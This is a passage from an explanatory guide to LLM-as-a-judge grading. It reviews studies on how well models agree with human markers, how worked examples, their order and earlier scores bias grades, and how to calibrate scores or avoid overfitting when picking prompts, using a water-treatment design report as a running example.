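| Plots from a laboratory skills course | 1,400 | Three markers | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| School and textbook answers | 1,151 | Three markers | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| University exam answers | 771 | The person who set the question | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Sets of five short essays | 55 | Five markers | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Plots have properties that a grader can check, such as axes, units, labels and sensible scales. The models also saw the notebook that led up to each plot, which the human markers did not. The correlation is probably higher than in an ordinary class, because the set mixed students' work with plots made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The human markers gave students 64.3 out of 70 on average and the AI submissions 40.7, and such a wide gap makes ranking easier. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote all the exam, school and textbook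 answers.

The human markers hardly agreed about the essays. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.05, and the intraclass correlation for a single marker was 0.035. Averaging five markers gives a reliability of about 0.15, so even a perfect grader would be expected to correlate with their average at only about 0.39. We can't tell from these essays whether a model grades well, because the human marks contain so little information about quality.

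Reference solutions explain another part of the difference. On the school and textbook questions, the average of the models' marks was off by 12.7% of the available marks without a solution and by 8.3% with one. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied deliberately false solutions, for example with a sign flipped or a number ten times too large, the error rose to 31.6%. The models mostly graded by the supplied solution rather than their own knowledge of physics. In five cases, all the models gave zero to a fully correct answer because it did not match the false solution.

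Even a correct reference solution can mislead a grader if the task has more than one good answer. On the computer-vision exam, removing the solution turned Gemini Flash-Lite from 1.8 points too harsh to 3.3 points too generous, so the solution had helped it find mistakes. But the MAE of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell by 3.1 points without the solution. With it, Qwen had been far too harsh, possibly because it penalised code that differed from the solution. On the machine-learning exam, removing the solution made almost no difference to Qwen. For the report on well water, a reference solution based on chlorine dosing could lead a grader to mark down a sound case for aeration.

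A list of points that any good report should cover avoids this problem. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to grade AI-written research reports. For each of 50 tasks in 13 fields, an expert lists the content that an adequate report needs, as statements that a grader can check against the text, and another expert in the field reviews the list. The LLM grader receives this list and 101 rubric items that are the same for every task.

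A separate program checks the report's factual claims against outside sources. If a sentence has no citation but depends on an earlier sentence that has one, the program checks it against that citation. For example, one sentence in a technical report might cite a measured efficiency and the next might explain it without citing anything, and both need checking. Han and colleagues give the grader the subject knowledge that a general rubric leaves out, but experts have to write a new list for every task.

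The choice of metric can also make results look more different than they are. In the OpRaise study, the models were off by 5.2 points on average at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham. One likely reason is that marks were more spread out at Cambridge. Agreement on the degree band depends on where marks fall, since 59 and 60 are in different bands. Overall marks can also hide larger errors in their components. With one of Kay and colleagues' procedures, GPT-4o's overall marks were 7.1 points too high on average, but its marks for content were 16.1 points too high.

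A model that grades one assignment well may not grade the next one well. Across the 17 open models, MAE on the computer-vision exam had almost no correlation with MAE on the machine-learning exam (−0.07). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the weakest on one and among the best on the other. Letting Flash-Lite reason before it answered closed about three-quarters of its gap to Gemini 3 Flash. Removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of items changed Flash-Lite's MAE by at most 0.12. This result comes from grading code with a reference solution, and a grader of design reports may depend much more on its guidelines.

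### Middling marks, leniency and length

Most of these studies show central tendency, meaning that the models' marks cluster toward the middle of the scale. In OpRaise's data, the models' marks had between 47% and 82% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and the university. The models marked essays several points higher than people did when the human mark was 50, and several points lower when it was 75. The models' scores for the physics plots also varied less than people's, with standard deviations of 15.0 and 21.8 percentage points respectively. No model gave any of the journal articles the lowest score, one star.

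Some of this compression is a statistical effect, not a fault in the models. An exceptionally high mark from one grader is often partly luck, so a second grader would tend to give the same essay a lower mark. Random error also widens the spread of human marks. If two graders' marks have a correlation of 0.5, about half of the variance is error, so a perfect grader's marks would have only 71% of the standard deviation of a single human grader's. They would also rise by only 0.5 points, on average, for each extra point from that human grader.

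OpRaise's figures are therefore partly what a good grader would produce, although 47% is low. The slope of 0.038 in Kay and colleagues' study is too small to explain this way, unless the academics' marks were almost entirely noise. A grader of technical documents with this fault would miss the unsafe design that should fail and the outstanding one that deserves a prize.

Telling the model about its bias toward middling scores helps only a little. Some of OpRaise's prompts warned against such scores and described the usual distribution of marks, but even the best prompts did not remove the bias. Fine-tuning did more on the computer-vision exam. Before training, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's totals was 2.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the graders' averages. After the five models were trained on both exams, their standard deviations were between 7.3 and 7.5.

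Language models are sometimes more generous than human graders and sometimes harsher. ChatGPT was too generous on the bioscience essays in seven of eight set-ups. Without worked examples, the models in the Durham study scored the physics essays about 14 points lower than the human markers did. In the study of data science projects, Claude Opus 5.5 was 41 points too harsh. Most open models were too generous on the machine-learning exam, but on the computer-vision exam some were too generous and others too harsh. No single correction for leniency will work in every case, so designers have to measure the signed error for each model, prompt and assignment.

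Some evidence also suggests that models reward length and elaborate language. In OpRaise's data, models tended to give higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences, more varied vocabulary or more connecting words. These associations were small, and the strongest was with vocabulary. Human marks had almost no relationship with any of these features, which suggests that the models weren't just recognising better essays. The comparison was observational, though, and measuring the bias directly would require an experiment that changes the wording but not the content.

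Language models that favor fluent prose don't always favor machine-written text. Human markers in the Durham study gave student and AI essays nearly the same average marks, 66.2 and 66.4, while the models gave the AI essays lower marks than the students' essays. The models might have marked the AI essays down for generic content, or for a style that didn't bother the human markers. For technical reports, the safest test is to have the grader score a concise and a padded version of the same report, then compare the scores.

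### When different models make the same mistakes

OpRaise's three models agreed with each other far more than with people. Every pair of models had a QWK above 0.74, while their combined marks had a QWK between 0.33 and 0.61 with the human marks. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in the judges they compared. On one set of chatbot replies, QWK averaged 0.66 between two judges and 0.31 between a judge and the human labels.

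The language models in that comparison also repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, only about half would have matched. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated these errors too. But matching answers are not necessarily shared mistakes, because all competent judges will disagree with a human label in the same way if the label is wrong or depends on a convention that the criterion leaves out.

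Yeadon and colleagues worked with the short physics answers, not technical documents, and inspected those on which all five models contradicted the human markers. Without a reference solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the markers had given zero. Most of these answers had plausible numbers and units but a wrong final value. Giving the models the correct solution reduced such cases to two. However, it increased the number of answers that deserved full marks but were rejected by all five models, from nine to 12. One rejected answer gave the difference in length between two sports fields as 9.361 yards, where the solution had 9.4.

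At least one of the apparent mistakes is debatable. A question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer gave the force from the water alone, while the official solution also included air pressure. A person who had not seen the solution might also have accepted the answer. Still, most of the unanimous errors look real, and they show that five models from five companies can accept the same wrong number.

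This limits what a panel of models can do. On the Durham exam answers, the average of the five models' marks had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the human marks, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, but a slightly larger average error. In OpRaise's study, combining the models did not remove central tendency, because all three had it.

Disagreement between models is more informative. OpRaise's three models all chose the same degree band for only 56% of the essays. Human review could sensibly start with the other 44%, but reviewing only those would not be enough, since all three models can agree on the wrong band.

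After fine-tuning on both computer-science exams, the models made larger errors on submissions that the two human graders had scored differently, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.48. Models without fine-tuning showed no consistent pattern. Habibullah and colleagues interpret the remaining errors as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous in those cases. If so, more training would not remove the errors, and someone would have to decide how the rubric applies.

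## How worked examples change the scores

When a level descriptor is ambiguous, a worked example can show how experts apply it. The engineer gave the extract on aeration a 3 even though it lacks a pH value, which shows that the omission doesn't rule out that score. But the extract also has many features unrelated to its score, and a language model may respond to those instead.

### What a model can take from an example

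In few-shot prompting, the request includes worked examples, which change the probability of each token the model writes afterwards. The examples don't change the model's weights, and nothing carries over to the next request, so the program has to send them again with every report.

Scored examples can show a model where the boundary between two levels lies, such as how much evidence separates a 3 from a 4. They also show the reply format and suggest how often each score occurs, so three 4s and one 2 may bias a model toward 4s. They contain accidental features too, such as the best report's topic, length or position in the request. Only the level boundaries need to come from examples, because a line of instructions can set the format. The score frequencies and accidental features make a score depend on something other than the report being graded.

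Worked examples can have strong unwanted effects. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) cites earlier research on classification in which the mix of labels in the examples affected a model's answers more than whether the labels were correct.

### How many examples, and from which levels

One of the clearest tests of which scores worked examples should show comes from interviews rather than technical documents. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) used transcripts of 1,001 answers by applicants to university healthcare courses. Experts had scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine criteria for skills such as empathy. Without examples, the Llama models in the study scored too generously.

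On a question about consoling a grieving friend, three examples, one each from near the bottom, the middle and near the top of the human marks, raised the average QWK from 0.215 to 0.363. Showing only high-scoring answers reinforced the models' tendency to score too high. Showing only low-scoring answers also did worse than the mixed set, because the models had no example of a top answer. With four or five examples, agreement fell, and the scores moved strongly towards that of the last example.

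Using more than three examples can still help, however. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), a study of essay grading, 12 examples (two for each score level) raised a single grader's QWK by about 26%. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) tried between two and ten examples with GPT-4o, half positive and half negative, and ten worked best.

The length of the documents may explain part of the difference. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) tested models that sorted texts by reading level. On average, the first example per level raised the rank correlation with the correct levels from 0.603 to 0.646, and further examples did not raise it more. But on the collection with the longest texts, the correlation fell with every added example, from 0.797 to 0.751. On the collection with the shortest texts, it rose from 0.553 to 0.642. Exact accuracy kept rising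 on every collection, so extra examples can help a grader pick the right level even when they make its ranking worse.

Including several complete design reports as worked examples would make the prompt very long, so a prompt designer may prefer extracts. But an extract doesn't teach the grader to look elsewhere in a report for evidence, such as a pH value that is missing from the section on aeration but might be in an appendix.

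The choice of which score levels to illustrate also depends on which grading decisions matter. For their study of journal articles, Thelwall and Mohammadi considered showing only a one-star and a four-star article as examples. This would have marked the ends of the scale but helped little with the common choice between three and four stars. Showing only a three-star and a four-star article would have left out the rare weak papers. They chose one article per level and found weak evidence that this helped.

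They also limited the effect of misleading examples. For each field, they picked two articles from outside the test set at every star level, and the program chose one of each pair at random for every request. This gives 16 possible sets of four examples, so a misleading example affects only some requests. Averaging several scores for the same article then reduces the influence of any one example.

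### Similar examples or a fixed set

A program can search the marked reports for those most similar to the new one instead of using the same examples every time. A report on aeration would then come with examples about aeration. But the search usually matches subject and wording, not quality, so the closest reports may all have the same score.

In the interviews, about 85% of the human marks were 4, 5 or 6, so the three most similar answers shown to the model rarely included a weak one, and its agreement with the human marks was poor. Huynh and colleagues got better results by starting with the fixed set of low, middle and high examples and replacing only one with a similar answer from the same part of the scale. This gave a QWK of 0.329, still below the 0.363 from the fixed set.

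In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) used 101 school-leaving exams that one person had graded from 1 (best) to 5 (fail). They ran the full comparison with Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of four open models that could do the task reliably. In one set-up, the model first graded several reference texts and received the correct grade after each one. When the program chose these texts by similarity, very good or very bad ones often shifted the model's later grades towards their own. A fixed set of a perfect, an average and a failed text worked better.

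Similar examples did no obvious harm when the model received the reference texts all at once, without grading them first. QWK for the final grade was 0.48 with the single most similar exam, 0.46 with a fixed set of the best, average and worst exams, and 0.29 without examples. Kubesch and colleagues doubt the 0.48 result, because the same set-up performed worse on separate parts of the exam, and they ran most set-ups only once. Their argument against similar examples therefore applies mainly to the turn-by-turn procedure.

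For technical documents, the evidence is similar but weak. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score 232 submissions to a machine-learning conference on a scale of 1 to 10, using only their titles and abstracts. Adding the three most similar papers from the previous year, with their reviewers' scores, lowered the rank correlation with the human scores from 0.422 to 0.369 and raised the signed error from +2.13 to +2.51.

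Huang and Zhou mainly blame the drop in correlation on the narrow range of their examples. They picked only papers whose reviewers all gave the same score, and none of these scored above 8. With only 232 papers, the drop could also be chance. The model's leniency is harder to explain. Showing a model typical scores evidently doesn't make it give similar ones, since the example papers averaged 5.14, almost the same as the papers in the test, but the model's own scores averaged about 7.7.

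### The order of the examples

Changing the order of the worked examples can change the scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using the same five examples in five different orders, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This was not a grading task, and other models may be much less sensitive to order.

In Kubesch and colleagues' turn-by-turn set-up, the model graded too harshly when the reference texts ran from best to worst, and too generously when they ran from worst to best. Both results fit a shift in grades towards that of the last example, which Huynh and colleagues also saw with four or more examples. Kubesch and colleagues then tried two mixed orders, which did worse on good and bad texts. Both ended with an average text, so the same shift could explain this result by moving every grade towards the middle.

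No single order is neutral if the last example has the most influence. With one low, one middle and one high example, a designer could score each report three times, with a different example last each time, and average the results. To avoid tripling the cost, the designer could instead try the three orders on a small batch of marked reports and measure the signed error of each. If the error hardly changes between orders, one order is enough.

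### The balance of scores

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the mix of verdicts in the examples makes a judge more lenient. Their judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It read a written answer to a question about a video, compared it with a reference answer, and accepted or rejected it. The researchers kept 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. The table shows the share of answers that the judge accepted:

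| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two accepted, two rejected (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two accepted, two rejected (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| *Human consensus* | *56.5%* | *63.5%* |

Examples that were mostly positive raised the judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 points above the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 points above it on the other. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Examples that were mostly negative did not lower the acceptance rate.

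The result comes from only one set of examples in each direction. The mostly positive set also had a different mix of question types, although Ahmad and colleagues argue that this could not explain such a large jump. They suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so positive examples strengthened that tendency while negative ones only offset it. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted about as many answers as people did, which gives this explanation little support. Nobody has shown that the same asymmetry occurs on a five-point scale or with a current model.

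The finding still matters for grading reports, because people who collect examples tend to pick good ones. A set of three reports scored 5 and one scored 3 shows what an excellent report looks like, but it may also suggest that most reports are excellent.

The choice of examples can affect scores, as can their verdicts. With one example in the prompt, the judge accepted between 53% and 71% of answers to the NExT-QA test questions, depending on which of five examples it saw. Part of this variation came from the answers, because the model that wrote them saw the same example. With four examples, the range shrank to about four percentage points, excluding the mostly positive set. Someone who tests a grader with one set of examples therefore can't tell how much of the result is due to that set.

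### How much examples help

The gain from examples is often small. In their chemistry test, Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five examples, balanced between "met" and "not met" verdicts. Its agreement with the teaching assistants on 819 decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of these decisions, 54 improved and 32 got worse, for a net gain of 22. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. The decisions also came from only about 120 answers, and Rao and Callison-Burch don't claim that the gain is statistically significant.

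Even with five examples, the model also rarely agreed with the teaching assistants on the criterion for partially explaining a relationship. One reason may be that the examples were balanced. The assistants had given credit on this criterion to about 17% of students, so a balanced set shows credit roughly three times as often as it really occurs. Another possible reason is that Autorubric by default shows the verdict for each example without an explanation. The model would have to infer that a full explanation excludes credit for a partial one, a rule a teaching assistant could have stated in one sentence.

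Rao and Callison-Burch removed the three examples from each prompt for the artificial chatbot conversations. Exact accuracy fell by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran each setting once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

Models that reason before replying may gain less from examples. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, the first example per level raised the rank correlation by 0.080 when models scored directly, but by only 0.016 for models with built-in reasoning. The difference between the two groups was much smaller on exact accuracy. Much of the evidence on examples comes from older models without such reasoning, so designers using a current model should test it with and without examples before paying for the longer prompt.

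### Boundary pairs

A typical 3 and a typical 5 differ in many ways, and a model may pick up on any of them. Two reports that are nearly alike but have different scores give the model fewer differences to pick up on. In *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) call these boundary pairs. Their system, GUIDE, finds pairs of student answers with similar meanings but different scores. A model then explains in writing why each answer got its score and not the next one up or down.

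For the design report, a boundary pair could consist of the original extract on aeration, which got a 3, and a second version with two more sentences:

> The well water has a pH of 7.4. In a jar test, aeration and filtering reduced the iron to 0.2 mg/L.

The engineer gives this version a 4 because the team has now shown that aeration works on this water. It falls short of a 5 because it still has no cost figures and doesn't state when the method would fail. Everything else is the same in both versions, so topic and style can't explain the difference in score.

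Chu and colleagues tested GUIDE with GPT-4o-mini on short answers about science and mathematics teaching. The table shows how often the model's score was exactly one level off on the two sets with a three-level scale:

| How the examples were chosen | Chemistry | Mathematics teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar answers | 40% | 42% |
| Fixed set without any selection | 31% | 37% |
| BRIDGE, which searches for the most accurate set | 24% | 32% |
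| GUIDE, with boundary pairs | 20% | 28% |

Similar answers alone did worse than a plain fixed set, so similarity seems to help only when the scores differ. BRIDGE achieved most of GUIDE's improvement over the fixed set. Like GUIDE, it searches marked data for a good combination of examples, but it doesn't look for boundary pairs. GUIDE led BRIDGE by four points on each test set. Each set had four tasks with only about 35 to 50 answers per task, so that lead amounts to roughly six or seven answers. The lead also combines the effects of the pairs and the written reasons.

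A model's reason for a score needs checking before it goes into a prompt. GUIDE gives the model the expert's score and asks it to justify that score, so the model will write a plausible reason even if the expert entered the score by mistake.

### Scored references without human marks

An example can make scores more consistent without bringing them closer to experts' scores. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on chatbot replies. For each of 1,753 questions, a judge model scored four replies from 1 to 10, and the result counted as correct if the best reply alone got the highest score. In one condition, the prompt also included a reply to a different question and the score the model had given that reply.

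This reference raised accuracy by one to two points from a baseline of 71.7%. A bad reply worked slightly better as a reference than a good one (73.8% versus 72.4%), but the difference is within the margin of error. A reference from another category of question worked as well as one from the same category. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores from the judge for each reply, accuracy was about 81.5% with or without the reference.

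The reference score came from the model, so it couldn't provide information about what people value. It probably just made the judge use the scale more consistently across replies, and averaging does that more effectively. The test also measured only whether the best reply ranked first, not whether the scores were too high or too low. Examples used to calibrate a judge to expert graders need scores from humans.

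### An earlier score for the same work

Showing a grader an earlier score for the document it is about to grade can pull the new score towards the earlier one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Unlike a worked example, the earlier score doesn't show where a boundary between scores lies. Anchoring can happen when a team resubmits a revised report and the program includes the first score, or when a second grader sees the first grader's score.

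In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. That score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but less than 0.1 for three of the Llama and Gemma models. The share of texts that reached the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 percentage points with Claude.

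The average drop was smallest for code reviews, at 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. Technical work with checkable content may therefore be less vulnerable, although the test included only five code reviews. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the previous score from that of the attempt number beside it. For GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, a previous score of 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as one of 3.9 did, so the model may have been responding to the text having failed before.

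Telling the model to ignore the earlier score does not reliably work. On one summarisation task, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points with the normal prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard the earlier score, and 0.63 with instructions to reason step by step. The warning did help on a different task, sorting marketing messages into three classes. Showing the model a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown.

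When models reviewed research papers, supplied scores influenced their final scores but were far from determining them. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had three open models review 98 health research outputs and supplied each possible score from 1 to 4 in turn. The final score matched the supplied one in 31.89% of cases, and the two had a correlation of 0.32. A model that ignored the supplied score and always gave the same paper the same score would match it in 25% of cases, so outright copying was rare.

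The written reviews changed along with the scores. When a supplied score corrected a score that was too low, the new review usually contained more praise and less criticism. A convincing explanation is therefore no evidence that the grader reached its score independently. Correct supplied scores improved accuracy, but a designer who already has the correct score doesn't need the grader. The simplest protection is to leave earlier scores out of the request. Starting a new conversation for each report also keeps out earlier submissions and their scores.

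### Three examples for the design report

Suppose the engineer wants three examples for "justifies the chosen method", one each at 1, 3 and 5. The original extract on aeration can serve as the 3. For the 1, the engineer chooses a fluent passage that gives no real reason:

> We chose aeration followed by sand filtration. Clean water is essential to public health, and rural communities deserve modern infrastructure that will serve them for generations. Our design reflects a strong commitment to sustainability, quality and innovation at every stage, from the first site visit to the final handover.

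The example with a score of 5 is plainer:

> We chose aeration followed by sand filtration. In jar tests, this method cut the iron from 4 to 0.2 mg/L, below the target of 0.3. Aeration would be too slow for our tank below pH 7, but the water has a pH of 7.4. Chlorine dosing cut the iron to 0.1 mg/L, but it would cost $900 a year to run, and the village can pay $400. Aeration would cost $150. An ion-exchange filter clogged within a week.

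All three extracts are about aeration, so the choice of method doesn't predict the score. The weakest extract is longer than the middling one and more polished than the best, which makes it harder for the grader to mistake length or style for justification. The grader could still learn something wrong from each example.

The grader could learn from the passage scored 1 that remarks about public health lower a score. It might then mark down a sound report that opens with a few such sentences. The engineer should explain in writing that the passage scored 1 because it gives no reason to choose aeration over any other method, not because of its tone.

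The grader could learn from the example scored 3 to ask for a pH value in every report, whatever its subject. The reason given for the score should therefore start with the general problem, that the team has not shown that the method works under the conditions on site, and then give the missing pH as an instance of it. The grader could also infer that any competent report deserves a 3, especially if this example comes last.

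The example scored 5 is the riskiest because it contains so many figures. The grader could learn to reward numbers without checking whether they support the choice, or to accept only jar tests as evidence and mark down a team that cites a good published study. It might also treat aeration as the right answer. To check for these problems, the engineer can have the grader score a well-argued report that chooses chlorine dosing, and then change the figures in the example so that aeration misses the target and costs more than the village can afford. If the grader still gives the altered extract a 5, it is rewarding the presence of figures rather than the argument.

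## Fitting the grader to human marks, and overfitting

An engineer who adjusts three worked examples until the scores look right is fitting the grader to human marks by hand. Designers can also fit it systematically, by correcting the scores afterwards or by changing the prompt, the rubric or the model. A more flexible method can fix more faults, but it needs more marked documents because it can fit chance features of a small batch as easily as the expert's standard.

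| Method | What it changes | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Adds one number to every score | Constant leniency or harshness |
| Linear rescaling | Multiplies every score by one number and adds another | Leniency, and scores that are too close together or too far apart |
| Monotone rescaling | Replaces each score with a new one and never reverses their order | Uneven steps, such as 4s that should be 3s when the 5s are right |
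| Choosing a prompt or a set of examples | The request to the model | Wrong rankings, if one of the candidates avoids them |
| Rewriting the rubric | The criteria and level descriptors | Wrong rankings that come from vague or missing descriptors |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Habits of the experts that nobody has put into words |

Fine-tuning brought weak open models below the human floor on the two computer-science exams, but it took about 3,900 marked answers. Few people who grade design reports have that many, so the simpler methods matter more to them.

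### Rescaling the scores

To apply a shift, the designer measures the signed error and subtracts it from every score. Linear rescaling also adjusts the spread. Grader A, which gave the ten design reports only 2s, 3s and 4s, shows how it works. The straight line that best predicts the engineer's marks from A's scores is:

rescaled score = −2.756 + 1.805 × LLM score

This turns a 2 into 0.9, a 3 into 2.7 and a 4 into 4.5. On these ten reports it raises QWK from 0.75 to 0.92, but the four best reports still share one score.

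A best-fitting line can also make central tendency worse. Its slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations (human over LLM). If the two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, the slope is 0.5, and the rescaled scores have half the spread of the human marks. The line minimises the average squared error by moving every uncertain score toward the mean.

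Quantile matching avoids this by giving each LLM score the human mark at the same percentile. If 10% of LLM scores are 2 or lower and the lowest 10% of human marks are all 1s, a 2 becomes a 1. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, quantile matching would keep the full spread, but its mean squared error would be a third higher than the line's. It is the better choice when getting the right number of reports at each level matters more than minimizing the error on each report.

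*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 methods for calibrating four language-model graders, using AI-written replies and summaries that people had scored from 1 to 5. It tested each method on the 30% of the data held out from fitting. A version of quantile matching performed best overall. It cut the median MAE by 31%, to 0.53, and raised exact agreement with the human scores by a similar proportion, to 55%.

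Calibration did not improve the ranking. The median rank correlation with the human scores was 0.494 both before and after. Monotone methods can change the order of the documents only by creating ties, and the other methods did not improve it. A grader that scores a fluent report with no test data higher than a plain one with thorough test data will still do so after rescaling.

Adding a second input to the rescaling can change how responses rank. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a rescaling that uses both the LLM's score and the response's length. This improved the ranking, because LLM judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality. With this correction, a padded report and a concise one with the same raw score would get different final scores.

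Rescaling also cannot move scores beyond the ends of a scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three LLM graders scored medical diagnoses more strictly than expert panels did. The researchers used 330 panel scores to fit isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing set of replacement scores closest to the human marks. This raised the LLM scores, but the maximum was still 5, so the scores ended up closer together.

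The safe choice of method depends on the number of marked documents. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found linear rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 marked items, where the 95% interval for the result included zero. Showing the judge the same items as worked examples did better. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple linear correction did better with 100 marked items, while a flexible method that reshapes the whole distribution did better on every measure with 1,500. Subasic and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from the first marks. For methods that fitted all their data at once, going from 10% of the available marks to 100% reduced the MAE by only 4.3%.

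More human marks did not help on the one dataset in which every question had its own rubric. No method calibrated the graders well on it, because a single correction has to average over criteria on which the grader may be lenient, harsh or accurate. Someone building a grader for design reports should therefore fit separate corrections for "justifies the chosen method" and "calculations are correct".

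### Correcting an average with a few human marks

Sometimes nobody needs a corrected score for each report. A university might only want the average mark of 2,000 design reports, for example to see whether a new course has improved them. An LLM can score all 2,000, and an engineer can mark a random sample to measure how far off the LLM is:

corrected average = average LLM score on all reports + average of (human mark − LLM score) on the sample

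Suppose the LLM's average mark is 3.6, and on 100 sampled reports the engineer's marks are on average 0.4 lower than the LLM's. The corrected average is 3.2. If the differences between the engineer's and the LLM's marks have a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.06 to 3.34. The engineer's 100 marks alone, with a standard deviation of 1.2, would give an interval about 70% wider.

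This interval is valid even if the LLM is badly biased, because the random sample measures the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the general approach, prediction-powered inference, and notes that it doesn't require a model of how the LLM makes its mistakes. But the sample has to be random. If the engineer marks only the reports that look doubtful, the correction will reflect only the LLM's bias on those reports. The marks must also be new. If the designer has already tuned the prompt on those 100 reports, the LLM's errors on them will be unusually small.

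Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives how much human marking this saves. The saving depends on R², the squared correlation between the human marks and the marks predicted from the LLM's scores. With an R² of 0.70, 65 human marks and 2,000 LLM scores give as precise an average as 200 human marks. More LLM scores would hardly reduce the human marking further, because that precision requires at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 human marks.

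An R² of 0.70 means a correlation of 0.84, which is higher than in most of the studies of essays and proposals. At a correlation of 0.5, the engineer would need about 154 human marks by Kim's formula, instead of 65. The engineer can reduce the number of human marks a little further by sampling more heavily where the LLM predicts badly, as long as the calculation accounts for the different sampling rates. In Kim's examples, this reduced the number by at most 12.9%.

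When agreement is high, researchers often report the kappa, skip the correction, and run significance tests on the raw LLM scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which this produced too many false positives. For many agreement statistics, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that an accurate grader's scores contain little noise, so even a small bias can produce a statistically significant result.

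For example, two courses may produce equally good reports, but one teaches a more polished style, and the LLM gives polished reports an extra 0.1 points. If each course has 2,000 reports and the LLM's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the difference is 3.5 standard errors, which looks conclusive. Arawjo's software applies the correction automatically and reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human marks. Arawjo also suggests not using an LLM grader for this purpose if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

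The correction applies only to averages. It shows that the LLM's scores are 0.4 points too high overall, but not which teams' scores are too high.

### Choosing the best of twenty prompts

To repair a ranking, the designer has to change how the model grades. The simplest way is to try several prompts on the marked reports and keep the one whose grades agree best with the human marks. This is also the simplest way to overfit, because agreement can be higher on those reports than on new ones, even if the prompt contains no bad rule like the one about pH.

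Suppose a designer tries 20 prompts on 30 marked reports, and each prompt would match the engineer's score on exactly 60% of all such reports. On a sample of 30, each prompt's result varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or 8.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt will therefore appear to agree about this often:

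60% + 1.87 × 8.9% = 77%

All 20 prompts are equally good, so the chosen prompt's extra 17 points are luck, and it will fall back to 60% on new reports. With 300 marked reports, the standard deviation is 2.8 points and the best of the 20 prompts scores about 65%.

Real prompts don't make independent errors. The same model answers all of them and tends to find the same reports hard. If the results of any two prompts have a correlation of r, the lucky part shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r):

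| Marked reports | Best of 20, independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77% | 72% | 67% |
| 100 | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| 300 | 65% | 64% | 62% |

Twenty versions of one prompt with slightly different wording are probably closest to the last column. Prompts with different examples, rubrics or models are further to the left.

Chance can also keep a better prompt from scoring highest. If one of the 20 prompts truly agrees 70% of the time and the other 19 agree 60% of the time, with independent errors, the better prompt scores highest only about one time in four on 30 reports, but more than nine times in ten on 300. A designer with 30 marked reports should therefore compare a few prompts that differ for a good reason rather than dozens of small variations.

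### Rewriting the rubric from its errors

A program can also write new candidates by learning from the grader's mistakes. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, did this with 17,043 student answers to ten short-answer questions. These are far shorter than technical documents, but the procedure would be the same. It revises a set of instructions for writing rubrics, which Wang and colleagues call an assessment skill:

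1. **Generate.** Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, follows the current instructions to write a rubric for the question.
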